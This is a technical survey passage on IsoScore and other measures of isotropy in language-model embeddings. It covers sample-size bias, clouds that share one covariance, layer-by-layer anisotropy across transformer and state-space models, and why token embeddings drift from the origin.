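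Recent papers sometimes confuse IsoScore with entropy-based measures. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes IsoScore as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, from the variance shares to equal shares. That divergence is an entropy-based measure, equal to the logarithm of n divided by effective rank. It is 0 when the variance shares are equal, whereas IsoScore is 1. *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the published IsoScore formula and proposes a separate entropy-based score called IsoEntropy.

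### The six tests

Rudman and colleagues list six properties that a measure of isotropy should have and test for each one on artificial point clouds. IsoScore passes all six tests. They compare it with four other measures, adjusted so that a higher score is meant to indicate a more isotropic cloud: the average cosine, the partition score, intrinsic dimension divided by n, and variance explained.

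| Property | Test cloud | Required result | Rivals marked as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean invariance | A ball in 10 dimensions; every coordinate of the mean moves from 0 to 20 | Stays at 1 | Average cosine, partition score, intrinsic dimension |
| Scale invariance | An off-centre ball in 5 dimensions; the variance grows from 1 to 25 | Stays at 1 | Average cosine, partition score, variance explained |
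| Maximum variance | Ten variances; nine stay at 1 and one grows from 1 to 75 | Falls towards 0 | Average cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance explained |
| Rotation invariance | An ellipse turned by 120 and 240 degrees | Does not change | Partition score |
| Dimensions used | k equal variances in 25 dimensions; balls in 2 to 100 dimensions | Rises in a straight line with k; stays at 1 for balls | All four |
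| Global stability | A line of points running through a ball in 3 dimensions | 0.5 when the line and ball have equal numbers of points | Average cosine, partition score, variance explained |

The closed formula gives IsoScore's result in the first five tests without sampling. Moving the mean does not change the covariance matrix, rotating the cloud does not change the matrix's eigenvalues, and rescaling multiplies S² and Q² by the same factor, so none of these changes the score. In the maximum-variance test, PR is (x + 9)²/(x² + 9), where x is the growing variance. The score falls from 1 to 0.26 when x is 10 and to 0.03 when x is 75. In the 25-dimensional test, the score is (k − 1)/24.

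Several of the other measures' failures are serious and come from the weaknesses described in the previous section. In the 25-dimensional test, for example, the average cosine stays at about 0 no matter how many dimensions the cloud of points fills.

Other failures in the table do not reflect the property named in the row. Moving a cloud cannot change its estimated intrinsic dimension, because the estimate depends on the distances between points, which stay the same. Intrinsic dimension more likely fails that test because the test requires a score of 1 and the maximum-likelihood estimator is biased, tending to give too low a value for a ball in 10 dimensions. The table also marks variance explained as failing the scale test, although rescaling a cloud cannot change it. The partition score's failure under rotation probably comes from the coding error described in the previous section.

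Durdy and colleagues remove the partition score's dependence on the mean and scale by subtracting the mean from every vector and dividing by the average distance from the mean before computing the sums of exponentials. However, the corrected score can no longer get close to 0. For example, suppose half the points on a line are one unit to the left of the mean and half are one unit to the right. The average exponential is (e + 1/e)/2, or 1.54, along the line and 1 perpendicular to it. The corrected score is therefore 1/1.54, or 0.65, while IsoScore is 0, even though a line is the most anisotropic shape there is.

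### Do the six properties follow from the definition?

Rudman and colleagues present these properties as consequences of the definition of isotropy. The definition determines which point clouds should get the top score, but not how to rank the others.

Mean invariance is the best-justified property, since the covariance matrix does not depend on the mean. Invariance under rotation and rescaling is almost as well justified, because an isotropic cloud remains isotropic after either change, and it would be odd to treat anisotropic clouds differently. Durdy and colleagues, who wanted to measure the shapes of clusters in materials data, similarly say that moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a cluster should not change its score.

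The requirement on maximum variance is that the score should fall as one variance grows relative to the rest. This is reasonable, but many formulas satisfy it. One is the smallest variance divided by the largest, λn/λ1, which passes the first four tests. It equals 1 only for an isotropic cloud, does not depend on the mean, scale or orientation, and falls as 1/x in the maximum variance test. It also gives 0 to both a line and a flat disk in three dimensions, because each has a direction with no variance, and nothing in the definition rules this out.

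The dimensions-used test rules it out because the test requires the score to increase linearly with the number of dimensions a cloud fills equally. Choosing a linear scale makes the scores easier to interpret, which is a good reason to do it, but a score with a nonlinear scale would agree with the definition just as well.

IsoScore is not the only measure that fits this choice. Replacing PR with effective rank gives (effective rank − 1)/(n − 1), which also equals (k − 1)/(n − 1) when k variances are equal and the rest are zero. This alternative passes the first five tests, just as IsoScore does. But IsoScore is 0.004 and the alternative is 0.071 for the cloud with half its variance in one direction and half spread over the other 767.

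The global stability test, as Rudman and colleagues describe it, does not decide between them. It uses a cloud they call the "skewered meatball", which combines 1,000 points on a line in three-dimensional space with between 0 and 150,000 points from an isotropic Gaussian ball. They expect a good score to rise from 0 to 1 as the ball gains points and to equal exactly 0.5 when the line and the ball have the same number of points. But the result depends on the variance of the points on the line, which they don't specify.

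Let the ball have variance 1 along each axis and the line have variance s along its length, with both centred on the origin. If each contributes half the points, the variance of the combined cloud is (1 + s)/2 along the line and 1/2 in each of the two perpendicular directions. Multiplying all three by 2 does not change the score, so the variances can be taken as 1 + s, 1 and 1:

PR = (3 + s)² / [(1 + s)² + 2]

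The ball's total variance is 3, one unit for each axis. If the line's variance, s, is also 3, then PR = 36/18 = 2 and the IsoScore is 0.5, as the test requires. If s = 1, matching the ball's variance along a single axis, then PR = 16/6 = 2.67 and the IsoScore is 0.83. For a longer line with s = 10, the IsoScore falls to 0.19. Solving for an IsoScore of 0.5 gives only s = 3, so IsoScore passes the test only for a line of that variance. The alternative based on effective rank gives 0.69 at s = 3 and would pass only with a longer line, where s is about 5.8.

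With s = 3, the IsoScore is (1 − w²)/(1 + 2w²), where w is the line's share of the points. Even then, the score doesn't equal the ball's share. It is 0.21 when the ball has 25% of the points and 0.83 when it has 75%. IsoScore weights points by how much variance they contribute, so a small group of points far from the mean can outweigh a much larger group close to it.

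## What can IsoScore miss, and how many points does it need?

IsoScore depends only on the covariance matrix, which researchers estimate from a finite sample of vectors. A small sample makes the variance look more uneven across directions than it is, so the IsoScore comes out too low. Even with unlimited data, very different distributions of vectors can have the same covariance matrix and therefore the same score.

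### Small samples

After centring, N points vary in at most N − 1 directions. A sample of 700 points in 768 dimensions therefore has zero variance in at least 69 directions, even if the full cloud varies equally in all of them. A covariance matrix with zero-variance directions is called singular.

Rudman and Eickhoff tested the effect on 250,000 points from a 768-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four dimensions and 1 in the other 764. Its true IsoScore is about 0.86, and subsamples not much larger than 768 points consistently scored lower. They attribute the low scores to the covariance matrix being singular, which means that some directions have zero variance. Those directions cannot be the main cause, because a cloud with 699 equal variances and 69 zeros would score 0.91, above the true score.

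Most of the error comes from the directions that aren't empty. By chance, a sample spreads out more in some directions than in others, and principal component analysis finds those directions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, 768 points in 768 dimensions give sample variances from almost 0 to almost 4. Del Giudice (2020) describes the same bias in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, and notes that it is worst when the true variances are nearly equal.

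The size of the error follows a simple rule. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for the participation ratio (PR), which for vectors with all their coordinates observed becomes

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/(true PR) + 1/N

The cloud in the test has a true PR of 666. With 700 points, the rule predicts a measured PR of 341, which gives an IsoScore of 0.44, about half the true value. The predicted score rises to 0.79 with 7,000 points and 0.86 with 70,000.

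The 1/N term comes from comparing points with themselves. For centred points, PR equals the square of their average squared length, divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs. N of the N² pairs match a point with itself, and because a point is perfectly aligned with itself, these pairs add about 1/N to 1/PR.

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over distinct points. Subtracting the mean brings in products of up to four points, so the corrected estimate needs at least four points. They tested it on Meta's Llama 3 with 483 sentences in nine languages, representing each sentence by its final hidden state, a vector with 4,096 coordinates. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they removed sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right places.

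Rudman and colleagues advise using orders of magnitude more points than dimensions. This suits a nearly isotropic cloud, which would score about 0.5 with one point per dimension, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. But the error depends on the cloud's PR, not on the number of dimensions in the space. Meyer and Buys sample 5,000 token vectors for each layer. In 4,096 dimensions, a perfectly isotropic cloud would score only 0.55 with that many points, while a cloud with a PR of 40 would have a measured PR of 39.7. A measured PR is therefore close to the true PR when it is far below the number of points. Rudman and Eickhoff warn that underestimation affects nearly all earlier work on isotropy, but it makes little difference where hidden states have a PR in the single digits.

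The rule assumes that the centred vectors have similar lengths. If one vector in a hundred is ten times as long as the rest, the self-pairs of the long vectors dominate the average, and 5,000 points are equivalent to only about 200 of similar length.

Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures PR on vectors that are each an average of one token's hidden states over many contexts. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves an error that adds roughly the same variance in every direction. If a cloud has variance 1 in ten directions of a 768-dimensional space and none elsewhere, adding 0.01 in every direction raises its PR from 10 to 30. The variance within tokens differed by a factor of 700 between the training runs the paper compares, so the inflation differed too. *Through the Looking Glass* corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves,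 averaging each half, and using the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they tend to cancel.

### Blending in a larger sample

IsoScore\* is Rudman and Eickhoff's version of the score for small batches. It replaces the batch's covariance matrix ΣX with a mixture of ΣX and ΣS, the covariance matrix of a much larger sample:

Σζ = (1 − ζ) ΣX + ζ ΣS

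The rest of the calculation is the same as for IsoScore. The paper defines the blending weight ζ, which lies between 0 and 1, in two opposite ways. The pseudocode and appendices apply ζ to the larger sample, as in the formula above, but the main text applies it to the batch. The pseudocode's definition is the better one to use, because the paper's proof that IsoScore\* equals IsoScore at ζ = 0 relies on it.

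Rudman and Eickhoff found that scores for batches of 700 points became much more stable when they blended the batches with a separate sample of 75,000. Blending replaces the 1/N in the sampling rule with (1 − ζ)²/N + ζ²/M, where M is the size of the larger sample. For the test cloud, ζ = 0.2 gives a score of about 0.54 under the pseudocode's convention and 0.83 under the other convention.

The larger sample alone would give 0.86, so anyone who has one and only wants a measurement should use it directly. IsoScore\* is useful for training, where the score has to respond to the current batch. IsoScore selects the diagonal of a matrix, which is a linear and therefore differentiable step, but Rudman and Eickhoff say it has no derivative and so present IsoScore\* as the first differentiable version. The trace formula for PR is differentiable too, so the real improvement is the blending.

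A researcher who can't get a larger sample can add a multiple of the identity matrix to ΣX. This gives the empty directions some variance, but it also pushes every cloud's score towards 1, just as noise does. Del Giudice suggests methods that use the data to decide how much to reduce the large variances and increase the small ones.

### One dominant direction

Suppose a cloud in 768 dimensions has variance 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 767. Its PR is 1,767²/1,000,767, or about 3.1, and its IsoScore is 0.003. Without the high-variance direction, the cloud would be perfectly isotropic and score 1.

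For the same cloud, the effective rank can be as high as 697. In the previous section, we computed it from the shares of variance. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), define it for any matrix, using each singular value's share of the sum of all singular values. It never exceeds the matrix's ordinary rank, the number of non-zero singular values.

A researcher can apply this definition to the covariance matrix or to the centred data matrix, which has one row per point. The singular values of the covariance matrix are the variances, while those of the data matrix are proportional to the standard deviations. Taking square roots shrinks the ratio between the large direction and each of the others from 1,000 to about 32, and the large direction's share of the total from 57% to 4%. The choice of matrix matters at least as much as the choice of formula:

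| Formula | Applied to variances | Applied to standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.1 | 361 |
| Effective rank | 35 | 697 |

The two formulas belong to one family. Del Giudice writes it in terms of Rényi entropies, a generalisation of ordinary entropy with an adjustable order q, applied to the shares p1 to pn:

number of dimensions = (p1^q + … + pn^q)^(1/(1 − q))

As q approaches 1, this becomes the exponential of the ordinary entropy, and at q = 2 it is the participation ratio. A higher q gives more weight to the largest shares. As q goes to infinity, only the largest share counts, and the example cloud has 1.8 dimensions.

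Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of the effective rank supports using the covariance matrix. They show that the effective rank is the average number of coefficients per vector needed to approximate products of many independent random vectors, and in that argument the singular values are the variances of the vectors. For the example cloud, this average is 35. The 697 is a valid description of the data matrix, but it doesn't measure this average.

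Rescaling the coordinates before computing IsoScore can also change the score. If the high-variance direction is a single coordinate, dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation makes the cloud isotropic. If the direction is an equal mixture of all 768 coordinates, every coordinate already has the same variance, so the rescaling leaves the score at 0.003.

Which number is most useful depends on how the vectors will be used. Distances between points in the example cloud depend heavily on the large direction, so the low IsoScore is a fair warning to anyone who compares vectors by distance. But a trained classifier can give that direction a small weight and use the other 767. *Isotropy and Geometry of Pretrained Protein LMs* reports that most of its models "effectively" use between 2 and 5 dimensions, and the example cloud would fall in that range even though it varies in all 768. Also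 reporting the score without the top few components would show whether a model's vectors resemble the example cloud.

### Different clouds with the same score

The example cloud could be one long, thin Gaussian or two separate balls, each with variance 1 in every direction, centred 31.6 units to either side of the origin. The gap between the balls adds a variance of 999 along one axis, which gives the pair the same covariance matrix as the single Gaussian, so neither IsoScore nor effective rank can distinguish them. Each ball on its own has an IsoScore of 1, but the pair scores 0.003.

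IsoScore measures isotropy over a whole set of embeddings, so it can miss structure within clusters that studying each cluster separately would reveal. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025), a paper on image generators, measures isotropy within clusters of text embeddings and adds IsoScore as a global check, noting that it "does not locally measure isotropy".

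IsoScore also misses curvature. For example, the closed curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, up to cos 384t and sin 384t, lies in 768 dimensions. Its covariance matrix is exactly half the identity matrix, so its IsoScore is 1, even though the single number t locates any point on it. Chun and colleagues detect such structure by computing their corrected PR only for the points within a small distance of each point. In a test on noisy artificial data, this local PR approached the correct dimension as the distance shrank, while TwoNN, the nearest-neighbour method, greatly overestimated it.

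The shape of the cloud's edge doesn't affect IsoScore either, so a ball and a cube both score 1. But a cube, unlike a round Gaussian, isn't the same in every direction, because it has corners and faces. Del Giudice notes that the covariance matrix fully describes the pattern of variation only when the data follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Is it right to ignore the mean?

Rudman and colleagues say that isotropy is "by definition" unaffected by the mean. That is true under the definition they chose, but under the older idea of isotropy as having no preferred direction, a cloud of points far to one side of the origin would not be isotropic.

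Whether the mean matters depends on the operation. Adding the same vector to every point leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged, but it can completely change their cosine similarities, which depend on angles measured from the origin. In next-token prediction, adding one vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the scores for a given hidden state equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding one vector to every hidden state shifts some tokens' scores more than others', which changes the predictions.

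IsoScore ignores the mean, which is right for a measure of spread, but a study of cosine similarity also needs a measure of the embeddings' common direction.

"Centred" can also mean two things. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each coordinate's mean across inputs from subtracting each vector's mean across its own coordinates. IsoScore requires the first, which gives the offset cloud of (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9) a score of 1. Averaging along the wrong axis of the array does the second instead and turns the points into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), twice each, which lie on a line and score 0.

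### One name, several formulas

Published descriptions of IsoScore don't always match the original. For example, the appendix of *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, gives the Kullback–Leibler version mentioned earlier. Its full formula divides the divergence by log n and subtracts the result from 1. Like IsoScore, this version ranges from 0 to 1, but its value for the cloud with one dominant direction is 0.54 instead of 0.003.

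The error may be only in the paper's description. For one model with 28 million parameters, the paper reports an effective rank of 74% of the 384 dimensions and an IsoScore of 0.08. An unembedding matrix with that effective rank would score at least about 0.2 on the divergence formula, so the reported IsoScore probably comes from the original algorithm.

*Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) makes a smaller error when it says that the isotropy defect δ is "linearly transformed" into IsoScore. The original formula contains δ to the fourth power. Code that followed this description by returning 1 − δ would give the example cloud a score of 0.014, five times the correct value.

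The word "isotropy" alone is even less informative, because papers use it for different measures. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) includes among its isotropy metrics the average cosine distance between token vectors and the similarity of each token's vector to its sentence's average. Both are strongly affected by a common direction. The ICML paper uses "isotropy" for the partition score.

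### What to report

Researchers who publish a score should give the formula they used and describe the vectors. The ICML paper concludes that researchers should not analyse hidden states and the unembedding matrix interchangeably. For hidden states, the description should cover the model, the text, and whether each point is one token, the last token of a sentence or an average over several tokens.

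The layer matters because pooling vectors from different layers can create anisotropy. The pair of balls that scores 0.003 could represent two layers of one model, each perfectly isotropic but with a different mean. When Rudman and Eickhoff use IsoScore\* in training, they pool the hidden states of all layers, so their global score mixes the spread within layers with the distances between the layers' means.

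Reports of the score should include the number of points and the number of separate texts. Tokens from one passage share a context, so 5,000 tokens from ten documents carry less information than 5,000 that each come from a different document. Repeating the measurement on half the sample is an easy check. If the score drops noticeably, the sample is too small or the estimate needs Chun and colleagues' correction.

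Authors should also state whether they centred the vectors, rescaled the coordinates or removed any components. They should report the average cosine alongside IsoScore to show how strongly the vectors share a common direction. Ideally, they should publish the full covariance spectrum, which is only 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and a few thousand for larger models. Readers can use it to compute the participation ratio, IsoScore and either version of effective rank, and to see whether a low score comes from one dominant direction or from a gradual decline in variance across hundreds of directions.

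## How anisotropic are transformers, from layer to layer and model to model?

Early transformers were strongly anisotropic in every layer, as measured by IsoScore. Rudman and colleagues scored hidden states from WikiText-2 and found that no layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT or DistilBERT (a smaller six-layer version of BERT) reached 0.18. In 768 dimensions, a score below 0.18 means a participation ratio (PR) below about 139. The PR was close to 1 in GPT and GPT-2.

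The scores did not fall significantly from earlier to later layers. Researchers who used average cosine similarity had concluded that deeper layers were less isotropic. In Ethayarajh's measurements of GPT-2, for example, the average rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Both results can hold because the cloud of embeddings can move further from the origin at each layer without changing shape.

### Clusters inside the cloud

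Rudman and colleagues took their set-up from *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), by Cai, Huang and colleagues. Cai and colleagues were surprised that BERT and a similar model, ERNIE, work so well when most of their vectors have high cosine similarity to one another. The paper is better known for its argument that the vectors form isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces, and that isotropy exists at this local level.

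Like the earlier pair of balls, a cloud can be anisotropic as a whole and isotropic inside its clusters. Its covariance has two parts:

covariance of the whole cloud = average covariance within clusters + covariance of the cluster means

Larger clusters count for more in both terms. The means of k clusters vary in at most k − 1 directions. If ten round clusters lie far apart, the whole cloud has large variance in at most nine directions and small variance in all the others, so its IsoScore is low.

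Researchers disagree about how isotropic the clusters in real models are. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021), take the result of Cai and colleagues to mean that transformer embedding spaces are locally isotropic. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021), Rajaee and Pilehvar divided each model's vectors into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and subtracted each group's mean. BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, became almost isotropic within groups, but GPT-2 remained far from isotropic.

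Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the disagreement over GPT-2 may arise because Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity. This is plausible because centring clusters removes their common direction, so nearly all of them would appear isotropic by cosine similarity, whatever their shape.

K-means groups can also be isotropic when the data has no isolated clusters. A rectangle 100 units long and 1 unit wide, filled evenly with points, has an IsoScore of 0.0002. If k-means cuts it into 100 squares, each square scores 1, even though the rectangle has no isolated clusters. Evidence for isolated clusters has to come from gaps between the groups.

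### The profile through the layers

The share of variance along the first principal component shows a clearer pattern across layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) call this share "anisotropy" in *The Shape of Learning* and compute it after centring the vectors. They ran text from English Wikipedia through two kinds of transformer, decoders and encoders, and averaged the results over batches of at least 4,096 vectors. Decoders, such as GPT-2, see only the text before each token, while encoders, such as BERT, see the text on both sides.

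In the decoders, the first component's share was highest in the middle layers and lower towards both ends. The decoders included GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 2, Falcon and OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had flatter profiles.

The first component's share does not determine IsoScore, but it limits it. If the share is p1, the sum of all the squared shares lies between p1² and p1. The participation ratio is 1 divided by that sum, so:

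1/p1 ≤ PR ≤ 1/p1²

When the first component holds 90% of the variance, the PR is between 1.1 and 1.2, but a share of 10% allows anything from 10 to 100. We can therefore infer much less about the spectrum from the first component when its share is small.

Because of these limits, GPT-2 can have a bell-shaped profile by one measure and a flat one by the other. If the first component's share rises from 50% to 90% between two layers, PR falls from between 2 and 4 to about 1.2 or less. In 768 dimensions, however, the IsoScore falls by no more than 0.004, which is too little to see on a chart running from 0 to 1. The flat IsoScore profile in GPT and GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that the spectrum stays the same. Plotting PR, or the logarithm of IsoScore, would show such a change.

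Anisotropy also changes sharply near the end of newer decoders. Holmström and colleagues found that the average random cosine in the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families rises quickly after the input, stays high through most layers, and drops in the last two. Meyer and Buys found a similar steep drop in the final layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. IsoScore also improves in the final layer of most of the nine models they studied. But GPT-2's average cosine is highest in its last layer, so a steady rise with depth is not common to all decoders.

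*Isotropy Cliffs* reports that IsoScore rises through the early layers and then drops sharply in the middle-to-late ones, so not every profile matches the bell-shaped curve.

### Differences between model families

Holmström and colleagues studied 21 decoders from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They pooled 100,000 tokens from translations of the same sentences into ten languages. The average random cosine exceeded 0.85 somewhere in the middle layers of every model, which suggests that a strong common direction is widespread. In XGLM-4.5B, the average also dipped to 0.57 partway through.

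The number of principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance differs far more. At the selected layers, 2 components are enough in all five Qwen3 models, in SmolLM3, and in every BLOOM model with at least 1.1 billion parameters. The method never returns fewer than 2, so one might be enough in some of these models. Either way, their PR cannot exceed 2.1. The OPT models need between 464 and 3,477 components, and the XGLM models between 699 and 3,306.

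Some of the difference between model families may be a difference between layers. Holmström and colleagues chose the layer where a measure of sharing between languages was highest, but that measure stayed near zero in OPT and XGLM, so they used a different measure for those families. For the two smallest OPT models, the second measure selected the input layer.

A high component count also doesn't guarantee a high IsoScore. OPT-6.7B needs 2,144 of its 4,096 components to cover 90% of the variance, but the first component could still account for as much as 79%, with the remainder spread thinly over thousands of directions. PR would then be only 1.6. The counts show that OPT-6.7B has a long tail of small variances, which Qwen3 lacks, but they don't determine its IsoScore.

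Component counts can also exaggerate small changes. BLOOM-560M needs 20 components to reach 98% of the variance, while BLOOMZ-560M, a version trained further to follow instructions, needs only 2. But two components already covered at least 90% of the variance in BLOOM-560M, so the further training may have shifted only a few per cent of it.

### Token tables in six recent models

The rows of the embedding matrix form a separate cloud, which Shravan measured in six open models released between 2024 and 2025. The first two numeric columns below are from Shravan. The third is a rough estimate of the typical row length, calculated from the first two. If rows have similar lengths, the average cosine is about the square of the ratio of the mean row's length to the typical row length.

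| Model | Length of the mean row | Average cosine between rows | Estimated row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

Shravan describes gpt-oss-120b as about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. The estimated row lengths suggest that gpt-oss-120b simply has very long rows. Their common direction is modest, with a mean about 22% as long as a typical row, compared with 67% in SmolLM2-135M and 36% in Llama-3.2-1B.

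Shravan has no firm explanation for the large mean, but suggests that tied embeddings may have contributed. That can't be right, because gpt-oss-120b has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Neither of Shravan's measures determines IsoScore, so the six tables could rank in any order by IsoScore.

### Transformers and state-space models

Not all language models are strongly anisotropic. State-space models, such as Mamba, replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update as they process the text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the state-space models Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B with transformers of the same size, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B. They ran 1,500 samples of educational web text through each model and collected about 500,000 hidden states per layer.

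The transformers had substantially lower IsoScores and a larger share of variance in the first component. This held even for Pythia, which is less anisotropic than many other transformers. Neither measure changed much with model size, and additional Llama and Qwen models also had a dominant direction. Across five text samples, the IsoScores of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B varied by about 1% or less, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap.

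Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also report RankMe, the effective rank of the matrix of hidden states, which was higher in the state-space models in all but the final layers. They don't mention centring in their formula, and if the hidden states weren't centred, a common direction would count as one of the dimensions. The agreement between RankMe and IsoScore matters because a single dominant direction affects RankMe much less than IsoScore.

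Jamba2 mixes attention layers with Mamba layers, so the two can be compared within one model. After each attention layer, the first component's share rose and RankMe fell, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. This alternation shows that the two kinds of layer affect the spectrum differently even when trained on the same data. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz write in one sentence that IsoScore also increased after attention, but this is probably a slip, since elsewhere they describe the same change as a shift towards anisotropy.

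### Changes during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues examined checkpoints of two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, from different points in training. The first component's share grew and then levelled off. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz similarly found that in Pythia-1.4B, the share and IsoScore both moved steadily towards their final values and mostly settled within the first 25% of training.

Other measures of dimension rise and then fall during training. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with the nearest-neighbour method of Facco and colleagues and averaged it over the layers. In six decoders from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families, this average rose sharply early in training and later declined. Two other local estimators gave similar results in the models where the team tried them. RankMe also rose and then fell in Pythia-1.4B.

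Intrinsic dimension depends only on close neighbours, so it can rise while the first component's share is growing. Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret its later decline as compression into more compact concepts, but a count of dimensions cannot show that.

### Languages with less training text

Meyer and Buys asked whether the geometry of one model differs between languages. They ran translated sentences in 30 languages through nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and analysed each language's tokens separately. The models' developers do not disclose their training data, so Meyer and Buys estimated how much of it was in each language from the amount of text in MADLAD-400, a public multilingual web corpus. That amount ranges from over 200 billion characters for languages such as English and Spanish to under 100 million for Wolof and Luganda.

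They ranked the languages by amount of text and by each geometric measure, then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the final layer of all nine models, languages with less text tended to have higher average cosines and lower IsoScores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations with the amount of text were −0.95 for cosine and 0.85 for IsoScore. The correlations were weakest for Gemma 3 12B, at −0.25 and 0.25, which could easily occur by chance with 30 languages.

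In the middle layers, the correlation with the amount of text depended on the measure. At the three intermediate depths that Meyer and Buys tabulate for the Llama and Qwen models, it stayed between −0.73 and −0.93 for cosine similarity but ranged from −0.39 to 0.36 for IsoScore. Less text therefore goes with a stronger common direction through most of the layers in these models, but it goes with less even variance only near the output.

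A rank correlation can be strong even when the differences are small, and Meyer and Buys note that the differences in IsoScore are small. The writing system also matters. Amharic, the only language in the set not written in the Latin alphabet, had an unusual profile for its amount of text, though the main result holds without it. Tokenisers also tend to break text in low-resource languages into more and shorter pieces, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of token in each sample.

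### Speech models

In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025), Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski studied XLSR-53, a 24-layer transformer trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. Each of its vectors has 1,024 coordinates and represents about a fiftieth of a second of sound. They sampled 1,000 pairs of vectors from 1,000 Spanish recordings and obtained an anisotropy score of 0.46.

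Their formula for the score averages 1 minus the cosine, but they interpret a high score as strong anisotropy, which fits the average cosine itself. The average cosine is either 0.54 or 0.46, depending on whether the formula or the interpretation is wrong. In either case, the vectors share a direction. Pairs from the same recording were about as similar as pairs from different recordings, and the similarity was strongest in the last layers.

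In each layer from 1 to 23, one coordinate, called an outlier dimension, has a mean roughly three to ten times as large as that of any other. Its mean is 43 in layer 1, 286 in layer 21 and 28,145 in layer 23. In layer 24 the largest mean is only 2, probably because the model normalises its final output. The last layer would therefore look very different if measured before that step rather than after it, and the same problem can affect comparisons between text models.

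Rosina Fernandez and colleagues also report a standard deviation of about 129 million for the largest coordinate in layer 22. Because the mean is only 27,151, this figure is more likely a variance, which would make the standard deviation about 11,400. That coordinate would still vary enormously, so the layer would probably have a very low IsoScore, though they did not compute one.

### Which patterns depend on the measure

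| Pattern | Average cosine | First component's share | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoders are most extreme in the middle layers | A plateau in several newer families; GPT-2 peaks at the end | Yes | Often improves in the final layer; too close to 0 to judge in GPT and GPT-2 |
| Transformers exceed state-space models | Not compared | Yes | Yes |
| The level settles during training | Not compared | Yes | Yes, in Pythia-1.4B |
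| Languages with less text are more extreme | Most layers of Llama and Qwen | Not compared | Consistently only in the final layer |

The contrast between transformers and state-space models is the best supported, since it appears in IsoScore, the first component's share and RankMe on the same vectors. The first component's share supports the bell-shaped profile well, and the other two measures support it partially. The older claim that models become steadily less isotropic with depth is based on average cosine in a few early models. Newer models contradict it even by that measure, because their average cosine drops sharply near the output.

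## Why do token embeddings drift away from the origin?

In SmolLM2-135M, the mean row of the embedding matrix is about two-thirds as long as a typical row. Embedding matrices usually start as random numbers that average zero, so training must shift the mean away from the origin. One explanation, proposed in 2019, is that training keeps pushing the embeddings of rare tokens away from the hidden states. This does happen, but under plain gradient descent an equally large pull on other tokens cancels the push's effect on the mean. The two no longer cancel under Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models.

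### Rare tokens and the hidden states

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He et al., 2019) studied an English-to-German translation transformer that uses one table for embedding and unembedding. Almost every pair of rows in that table had a positive cosine similarity. In contrast, the rows of word2vec and of the output layer of a handwritten-digit classifier were spread around the origin.

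One explanation for the drift is how training updates the embedding matrix. A token's score is the dot product of its row in that matrix with the hidden state h. At each prediction, training raises the right token's score by moving its row towards h, and lowers the other scores by moving those rows away from h. A rare token is hardly ever the right one, so nearly all of its updates move its row away from hidden states.

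In the extreme case, a token never appears in the text at all. If everything else stays fixed, the best row w for it minimises the average over hidden states of

log(exp(h · w) + C)

where C is the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' scores. Every term falls as h · w falls. If one direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving w further along it always lowers the loss, and the best row is infinitely long.

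Gao and colleagues prove that a direction with a negative dot product with every hidden state exists exactly when the origin lies outside the hidden states' convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For hidden states (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), the direction (−1, −1) gives dot products of −2, −3 and −4. If (−2, −1) is added, no such direction exists, because the origin is halfway between (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and is therefore in the convex hull.

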